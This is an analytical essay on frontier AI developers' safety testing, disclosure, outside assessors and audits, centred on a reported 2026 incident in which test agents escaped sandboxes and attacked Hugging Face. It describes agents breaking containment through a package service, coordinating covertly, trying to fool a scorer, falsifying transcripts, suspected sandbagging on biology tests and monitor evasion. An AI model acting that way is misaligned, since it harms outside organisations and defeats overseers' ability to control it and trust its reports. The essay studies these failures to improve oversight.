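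Astra's developer might have tested whether an executive could predict the model's behaviour by asking, before the executive saw the institute's numbers, how often the model would leave its assigned targets if the instructions didn't mention the internet. An executive who knew only the honeypot result would have answered "almost never". Comparing that answer with the actual figure of 12 per cent would have shown how well the executive understood the model.

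GPT-6.2 would have been a harder test case because its biology results conflicted. OpenAI's tests showed slightly lower scores than before, while two outside groups reported something different: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, and he complains that OpenAI shows too little curiosity about falling scores. He may be wrong about the cause, but an executive who signs off on a biology rating after seeing these results should have some explanation for why they disagree, which an acceptable average does not provide.

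The method also makes use of unease, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a way to discover objections that nobody has yet put into words. In April 2025 OpenAI had that kind of evidence from its expert testers. It should have used that evidence to ask what could make a model feel off and still please users. The list of possible answers is fairly short and includes flattery.

This proposal has been only lightly tested so far. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of a book about extinction from AI, playing the roles themselves. They found that the exercise changed the design of the fictional system as well as its paperwork, which is encouraging. They have written tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to any, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish executives who understand from those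 who have only been well briefed.

If a regulator required statements of understanding, companies would probably learn to produce them without the understanding, as Power would have predicted. An AI system could draft a fluent one in a few seconds. Answers to an hour of questions from a tester who opposes the release would be harder to fake. The questioning would also require the tester to meet the person with authority over the release, which none of the three companies' published procedures requires.

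## Who relies on the reports and the outside assessors

A hospital that wants to use the model, a legislator drafting a law and a pension fund invested in the company can't call in the person who ran a test, as an executive at the developer can. They depend on what the developer publishes, or on an outside assessor who has seen more than they have. If they can't tell a good test from a bad one, a developer that mainly wants to reassure them has little reason to test well.

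### What customers can learn from a system card

Companies sometimes release a model before publishing its model card or system card, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier one. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

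Late cards can't have helped the people who were already using the model, though they don't show that the company skipped its tests. They also weaken part of the reassurance account. Customers took up all three models without a card, so cards can't be persuading most customers. If companies publish cards to reassure somebody, it is more likely to be regulators, journalists, large business clients or their own staff.

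A card that appears on time may still not support its conclusion. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and argued that they mostly failed to back up the companies' claims. One of his examples was OpenAI's model o3, which had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests in its card. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It didn't explain why those scores fell below its threshold or what scores would have exceeded it. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies weren't bringing out their models' full abilities, and that outsiders had too little information to judge how much this mattered.

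OpenAI may have had good unpublished reasons for its verdict. Three months after o3 came out, the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, which is roughly what "close" should mean. But readers of the o3 card had to take the company's word for the verdict. When a card gives scores and a verdict without the reasoning that connects them, readers can't tell whether worse scores would have changed the verdict.

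A reporting standard called STREAM, published that August, addresses this problem for chemical and biological tests. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and lists what a developer should disclose, including what each test measures, how staff ran it and how the results affected the decision. A developer could follow STREAM fully and still report a weak test, but other specialists would at least be able to see that it was weak.

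Developers also choose which outside findings go into a card. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* commits it to reporting the findings of outside testers "where possible and relevant". OpenAI included UK AISI's embarrassing supply-chain result in the Astra card, but a customer cannot know what OpenAI has left out of other cards.

### Governments as testers and as readers

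Government testers get closer access to a model than any customer does, and they sometimes need extra time to work out how serious a flaw is. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives more detail on the two flaws that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in ChatGPT agent. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other defences stood in the way. On further analysis, the team got past those defences by adding an agent hijacking attack, which plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. The full attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported in good faith that both flaws were harmless. Developers give outside reviewers anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

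This access depends on the companies' consent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models* describes an interview in which George Osborne, an OpenAI executive, said the company would comply. A company that dislikes the government's findings could presumably stop taking part.

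California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the lawsuit shows that years of system cards and frameworks had not reassured the state government with the most direct power over the company's disclosures.

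### The case for an auditor

Investors and insurers have no testing centre or prosecutor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like a financial audit. An independent expert would examine a developer's confidential records, check its safety and security claims, and publish a conclusion that investors, insurers and others could rely on.

The 48 authors want auditors to examine a company's information security, the models that only its employees use, and how it makes decisions about safety, in addition to testing models. An evaluator can measure a model correctly and still misjudge the risk if the company protects the model badly or its executives ignore the results. The authors don't think developers can solve the problem by publishing more, because some details have to stay secret and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway.

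The aim is "justified confidence", which an audit provides only to the extent that it could have found something wrong. The less the auditor has to take on trust, the closer an audit gets to this aim, and Brundage and colleagues set out four levels. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could they rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. So every current audit of an AI developer assumes that the developer is fairly honest.

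In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied the effects of this arrangement in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. This is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt an audit. Leniency might be harder to catch in AI audits, because nobody can check a model's risk of catastrophe by repeating a measurement, as the researchers did with pollution.

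A company's choice of auditor matters even when the auditors are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest auditor approves a sound safety practice 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 30 per cent of the time. Approval is then about three times as likely for a sound practice. If the company instead consults five such auditors, who judge independently, and hires one who approves, the chance that at least one approves is 83 per cent for an unsound practice and almost 100 per cent for a sound one. Approval is then only about 1.2 times as likely for a sound practice.

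To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body to audit the auditors. They also urge a search for other ways to fund audits. Some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would gain work and access if developers followed the advice. The argument's merits don't depend on who makes it, but most people who know enough to make it have a similar interest.

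### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has long given two reasons for using outside assessors. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots and the wish to "foster trust" in its evaluations. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

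On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. An embedded assessor works inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Training data and results, unreleased models, approved staff | OpenAI selects the staff, and the terms fix the models and periods |
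| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)? | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts, monitoring records | One training run, at first |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | A handful of models, selected evaluations, safety case documents | No publication about models that only OpenAI uses |
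| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal while it trains? | Internal models, studied with Goodfire's own software | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research had three days with a near-final Astra before its release. It will now have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is a great improvement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question is directly relevant to Astra, which OpenAI admits could evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

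METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope was "less expansive" than that. Within the chosen training run, METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire looks the least like an auditor. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug its training, and Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, compares this to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The arrangement therefore gives outsiders little assurance. It may still be as useful as the other three for detecting hazards, since the people who read the findings will be able to change the training.

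Mowshowitz notes as a serious omission that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The nearest thing to such a check is a follow-up of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how evaluation results inform decisions to release a model.

### What an employee would have

Apollo's assessors can't question OpenAI employees as freely as a colleague could. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that nobody from the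 four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025, the main warning was that some testers felt the model was slightly off. An assessor who had every score from that launch but no access to the testers would probably have missed it.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, described the access as "deep" and aimed at the tools and models that matter most for testing the company's safety claims.

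The assessors' access to unreleased models and raw reasoning is deep compared with earlier outside testing, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce will be on site for six weeks from early December. It can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

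### Who sees an unfavourable finding

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) That is largely true of access, but OpenAI may not suppress a finding because it looks bad. Apollo's terms let the company ask for redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". When deciding what to show Apollo, OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

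A difficulty remains when a fact is both confidential and unfavourable. Suppose Apollo Research finds that a training reward taught a model to hide its mistakes, and OpenAI removes the details because the reward is a trade secret. Apollo can still publish its conclusion and explain how the redaction weakens the public evidence for it, but readers then have to trust Apollo, just as they previously had to trust OpenAI. Apollo has argued elsewhere that an outsider who reviews sensitive material and reports only the conclusion makes the developer's claims more credible. That is true provided readers have some reason to believe the outsider would also have reported the opposite conclusion.

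Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. The rule keeps office rumours out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

Transluce controls the text of its report and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions. It also approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that only OpenAI uses. This is a large gap, because a developer's newest and least understood models are often the ones it hasn't released. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the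 complete version, so a serious finding could reach the people able to act on it without being made public.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The public got a broad summary in October. The two organisations had agreed not to disclose on their own anything OpenAI redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

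OpenAI received the detailed findings and the public only an outline, which is hard to explain if the review was meant to reassure, because the public document should then have been the main product. The episode is better evidence that two outsiders with good access can find hazards in three weeks that a developer's own staff have missed. Outsiders can't use the review to judge how safe the monitoring is now, because it covered the system as it stood by 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change, and under that rule these findings would have lapsed before most people heard of them.

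OpenAI's terms for publication seem to have loosened during the year. When METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. By October, OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports. The company still wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, which is one of the seven principles covered in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is ordinary good practice for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model lies to its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

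### Anthropic's terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic disputed that the sources' description fitted all of its discussions.

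The terms Anthropic then described depend on who the evaluator is. Evaluators that have already worked with Anthropic control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. METR, which Anthropic says has access like an employee's, therefore appears to have better terms there than at OpenAI. A new firm may have worse terms, because OpenAI claims a right to redact reports but not to approve them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator under the September pledge is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic and Faculty hadn't settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

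Anthropic defends requiring its approval of an evaluator's report while the two sides are still getting to know each other. A first-time evaluator is probably more likely to reveal a trade secret by accident. But the company can also refuse approval, and an evaluator that hopes to get better terms later has a reason not to annoy the company in its first report.

The companies also worry that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This conflicts with one of Apollo's main arguments for outside assessment, that a specialist group can build rare expertise by spreading its research over several developers. It would also make each assessor more dependent on a single client. Financial auditors see the secrets of competing companies and protect them with separate teams and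 confidentiality rules, so a complete ban may be stricter than necessary.

### Staff who were not reassured

Employees know more about the tests than any outsider and can cause a developer more trouble by leaving. If developers keep testing because it reassures people, employees should be among the most important people to reassure. Some have not been reassured. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

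A resignation of this kind shows that the company lost the confidence of one well-informed person. It is weaker evidence about whether the release tests work. Leike complained about the company's priorities and his team's struggle to get computing power, and someone could agree with him and still think that the tests caught most of what they were designed to catch.

In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators. OpenAI's ostensible reason, by Mowshowitz's account, was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. They later criticised the November terms, which they think make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward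 overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He said he asked colleagues why they were having such conversations, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

The researchers may judge OpenAI harshly because they have just lost their jobs, but Transluce, which has no such grievance, describes access in much the same way. The researchers' conduct also suggests that some of OpenAI's staff took detection seriously enough to want outsiders to see more. Their dismissal leaves it unclear how far the company agreed with them.

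The dismissals are hard to interpret because a developer could fire people for breaking confidentiality rules whether or not it sincerely wants outside scrutiny. It could be protecting rules that the arrangement depends on, or it could want only the appearance of scrutiny and be using the rules to punish staff who were too helpful. Telling which happened would require information that isn't public: what the researchers shared, whether the investigators needed it, and how OpenAI treated employees who disclosed comparable information for reasons unrelated to safety.

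Whatever the reason, the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful. An OpenAI engineer who notices something odd in a training run now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about talking to outsiders. The approved list and the formal confirmations may protect that engineer by making clear what is allowed, but they also make it likely that a manager will find out who raised the problem.

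Departures also affect the evidence that developers get from their own staff. In a safety department of 100 people, 20 might think the tests are inadequate. If 10 of them leave and everyone else stays, the share of doubters falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. A staff survey like the one Anthropic relied on for Claude Opus 4.6 would then be more reassuring, although the model would be no safer.

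## What incidents show about earlier checks

After an AI system causes harm, investigators can review the developer's records to find out whether anyone had tested for the hazard, whether the test found it, whether someone with the authority to act was told, and what that person did about it.

The answers separate failures that look the same from outside. Staff missed a hazard if they tested for it and got a clean result, as GS Yuasa did with its nail test. If nobody tested for it, the hazard was outside the scope of the tests, and we learn little about how well they detected the hazards they covered. In other cases staff found the hazard and the company carried on, either because executives accepted the risk or because they were told only part of what staff had found. A better test would not have helped in those cases, since the company already had the finding.

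Incidents give a biased picture of how well tests work, because a harm that a test prevented leaves no incident. Suppose one developer's models have 20 serious faults and its staff catch 18, while another's have 3 and its staff catch 1. If every remaining fault causes an incident, each developer will have two incidents, although the first caught 90 per cent of its faults and the second only 33 per cent. The newsletter attacksurfaceai mentions that, the day before OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach became public, the company reported that it had temporarily paused access to a different internal model, which had got round some internal controls. If that pause prevented a worse breach, the prevented breach would not appear in incident counts.

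### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Only a few staff used the experimental model, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Staff switched off the classifiers that block hacking in the public products to measure the models' full capabilities.

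Each agent (a copy of a model that works on its own with tools) had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that was connected to the internet and fetched software packages for them.

The tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Those that got stuck probed their surroundings, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the package service and use flaws in it to get onto the internet. They then found passwords and access keys that other people had carelessly exposed online, and used them to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material related to their tasks. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

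Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flag", the data that proves an agent has completed a task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR thinks they then attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

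Some agents also researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its graders and monitors see. But an agent could still have falsified its own transcript, which people may read to find out what happened in a test.

### The warnings OpenAI had

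OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem several times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
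| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and agents had administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked known routes and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert led staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

So the checks did find the hazard, but the late-May observation didn't reach the people who later had to decide whether testing could safely resume. This is structural secrecy much as Vaughan described it.

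On 27 June the responders had the essential facts, and the on-call staff let the run continue. That decision looks dreadful in hindsight, but unauthorized hacking is hard to spot during a hacking test. In ExploitGym, an alert about an agent scanning a network might mean that the agent was doing its job, though the same alert would be alarming in a payroll department. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

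The decision of 5 July is harder to defend. By then, agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure without anyone asking them to. Staff treated this as a security fault and repaired the service, closing the holes they knew about but not addressing the agents' tendency to look for holes. The repair seemed to work at first, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But the same kind of agents returned to the same kind of tasks, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July they were on the internet again, through a route nobody had blocked.

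According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in itself, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's personal website. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

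OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, when credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. The alert that started the investigation was about the agents' later attack on OpenAI, and nobody saw a link to Hugging Face at the time. Without the later attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the one on Hugging Face.

METR's report can't confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. However, the account is unflattering enough to OpenAI that the company is unlikely to have invented it.

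METR also discloses that OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and that its own staff worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, criticized OpenAI for setting restrictive terms while still taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the American agency for transport accidents, has after a plane crash.

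### Why a test before release came too late

Testing before release could not have prevented the attack, because the model that did most of it was never going to be released. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research drew a broader lesson in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's disclosure: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

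Six days before the attack, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argued that testers should look at models during training. It is mainly about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. A finished model could scheme undetected if it chose its moments well and nobody could follow its reasoning. An earlier version of the same model might have been clumsier, or its reasoning easier to follow.

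Developers can also remove the evidence by accident. Adjusting the training each time a model behaves badly is sensible, but repeated adjustments may suppress the behaviour without removing the goal behind it. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test versions saved during training, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded each time something went wrong. They could do this while the model trains, so it need not delay a launch.

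The Hugging Face agents wrote out their plans rather than scheming in this way, and some noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task. A test of the finished model might well have exposed the tendency if it had included impossible tasks and an opportunity to overstep them. So Hobbhahn's simpler point about timing fits this case better than Apollo's argument about hidden goals.

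OpenAI's later findings do support looking at training, however. When staff reviewed old training records, they found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the runs that produced the experimental model. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission had also risen sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behavior. One agent, told to recreate a program it couldn't see, found a flaw that let it copy the hidden original, and it got a good score. Anyone who had searched those records in May or June could have seen the trend. Apollo has an interest in saying such assessments are needed because it hopes to do them itself, but in this case OpenAI's own data support the claim.

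The evaluation also helped create the danger it was measuring. OpenAI gave persistent agents tasks that some of them could not complete, allowed them far more time to reason than customers get, removed the usual restraints and connected them to a shared service. In later experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software used with its public products.

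OpenAI can't simply leave those restraints on during a capability test. A criminal who steals a model won't use OpenAI's safety instructions, so a test that includes them would understate what the criminal could do. Without those safeguards, the sandbox has to contain the model. But OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well the model could break into computers, and the sandbox it had built would hold only if the model wasn't too good at that.

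The fact that OpenAI ran the test is some evidence against the reassurance account, because no customer or regulator was waiting for ExploitGym results on an internal prototype. OpenAI may also have wanted to know how well its research was going, a motive unrelated to safety. The failure looks much more like weak detection, though it is an unusual case because the checks worked and the organisation didn't put their results together.

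### Three breaches that Anthropic found in its old tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced three cases in which its models had also got into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the SC Media column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 past evaluation runs. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

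These agents could reach outside systems without breaking out because their tests were badly set up. In one case, a model solved its exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public software library, and computers outside the test downloaded and ran it. OpenAI disclosed another case of this type, in a test run by the outside evaluator Irregular. Staff had told the model it had no internet access when it did, and the model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to a human oversight. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single faulty scenario.

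A wrong setting explains only part of what the models did. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 4.7 realised its target was real and kept going, while an unreleased Anthropic model realised the same and stopped. The faulty set-up revealed this difference, which a perfectly sealed test might never have shown.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the tests were sealed, so Anthropic's checks did not cover this hazard until the review. The cases were also rare, and finding them took a search of the whole archive. If each case was a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a reviewer who read 300 random transcripts would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding one.

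The way Anthropic discovered the breaches counts in its favour. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim raised the alarm, and OpenAI would have had to explain itself eventually. Anthropic searched the archive for victims and then notified them. At least two had not known they were breached. A company that cared only about reassurance would have had a good reason not to look, and outsiders would not have noticed if Anthropic had skipped the review. The review is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was sincerely looking for hazards.

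This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face affair prompted the review, although SC Media doesn't say so, and after that affair every developer could expect awkward questions about its own tests. If other companies used the same faulty scenario, one of them might have disclosed the problem first. The review also came after the harm. Anthropic's staff had the transcripts all along, so the company had a record of the breaches but didn't detect them while the transcripts went unread.

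The two unaware organisations show that incident counts also leave out harms that nobody noticed. This biases the counts in the opposite direction from leaving out the harms that tests prevented. By October METR was investigating Anthropic's cases too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### California's allegations

In a November 2026 lawsuit, California describes OpenAI's record much more harshly. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims "on information and belief", which means the state believes them but has not yet proved them. No court has ruled on them.

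The complaint's central allegation is that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it deliberately removed the models' safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the suit treats the company's conduct as a public nuisance and an unfair business practice.

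The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It alleges that the company refused to give details and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

In its published account, which predates the lawsuit, OpenAI disputes some of this but agrees that its controls were too weak and that it could have responded earlier. It attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says it removes safeguards in such tests to measure what a model can really do. It also says that customers' data were unaffected and that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' actions. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and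 more monitoring.

The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face informed the company. According to the report, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI found out well after its agents had acted.

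If the figure of 80 is accurate, its meaning depends on when OpenAI drew up the list and what it counted. If staff logged the 80 escapes as they happened and went on testing in the same way, they found a hazard and accepted it. If they found most of the escapes later by searching old records, as Anthropic did, then the original monitoring missed most of them, but somebody later made a serious effort to find them. The list could also count an agent that fetched a forbidden web page and a swarm that took over a server as one loss of control each.

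California's theory also does not quite fit the reassurance account. The state says that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", and OpenAI could know this only if some of its earlier evaluations had worked. On this theory, the tests detected the hazard, and the company's statements about its precautions gave false comfort. If the state proves that OpenAI described oversight it did not have, the case would be one of the clearest examples yet of decoupling at an AI developer.

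### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed ExploitGym from its list of available evaluations on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the experimental model five days later. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Stopping a model that had just attacked two companies is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, since almost any company would do that. The wider delays were a larger sacrifice, but OpenAI announced them during a scandal, when a pause was also the most reassuring thing it could offer, so they could serve either safety or reassurance.

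The changes to monitoring are more informative. Before July, OpenAI used the monitors that read models' reasoning mainly on the coding agents its staff use, and less on research runs like ExploitGym. It has since extended them to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools.

OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. For the most severe alerts, the system now calls staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the 27 June run, which continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, would have had to stop unless somebody showed that it was safe. Columbia's managers had made the opposite demand of their engineers. Because the rule will interrupt expensive work, sometimes for nothing, a company interested only in appearances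 would have little reason to adopt it. Such a company might still have some reason to announce it, since outsiders can't see whether staff follow it.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff had studied this attack and used what they learned to improve the monitoring tools, so it is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. The June alert also shows that a lack of alerts was only part of the problem. A separate review by METR and Redwood, covered by Reuters, found a weakness in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

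Kumari reports that in October OpenAI described a tougher trial of its monitors, using recorded and simulated incidents that included attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. This is close to the planted-hazard study that would measure a detection rate directly. People who want to know why their check failed would be expected to run such a trial, so it favours the view that the checks detect hazards weakly over the view that they provide reassurance.

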